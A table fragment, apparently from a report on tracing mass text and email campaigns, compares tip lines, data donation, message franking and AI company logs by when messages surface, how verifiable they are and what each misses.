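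| Tip lines | Yes, if a recipient objects | Often | Weak for texts, strong for signed email | Screened recipients rarely complain |
| Data donation | Yes, even if recipients like the message | Yes, if collection is automatic | Weak for texts, strong for signed email | Needs many volunteers |
| Message franking | Only if a recipient reports the message and someone publishes it | Depends on the platform | Strong, but only the platform can check it | Doesn't cover ordinary texts |
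| AI company logs | Only if the company or an authority publishes them | Often not | Good for the customer's account, weaker for the campaign behind it | Misses models that senders run themselves |
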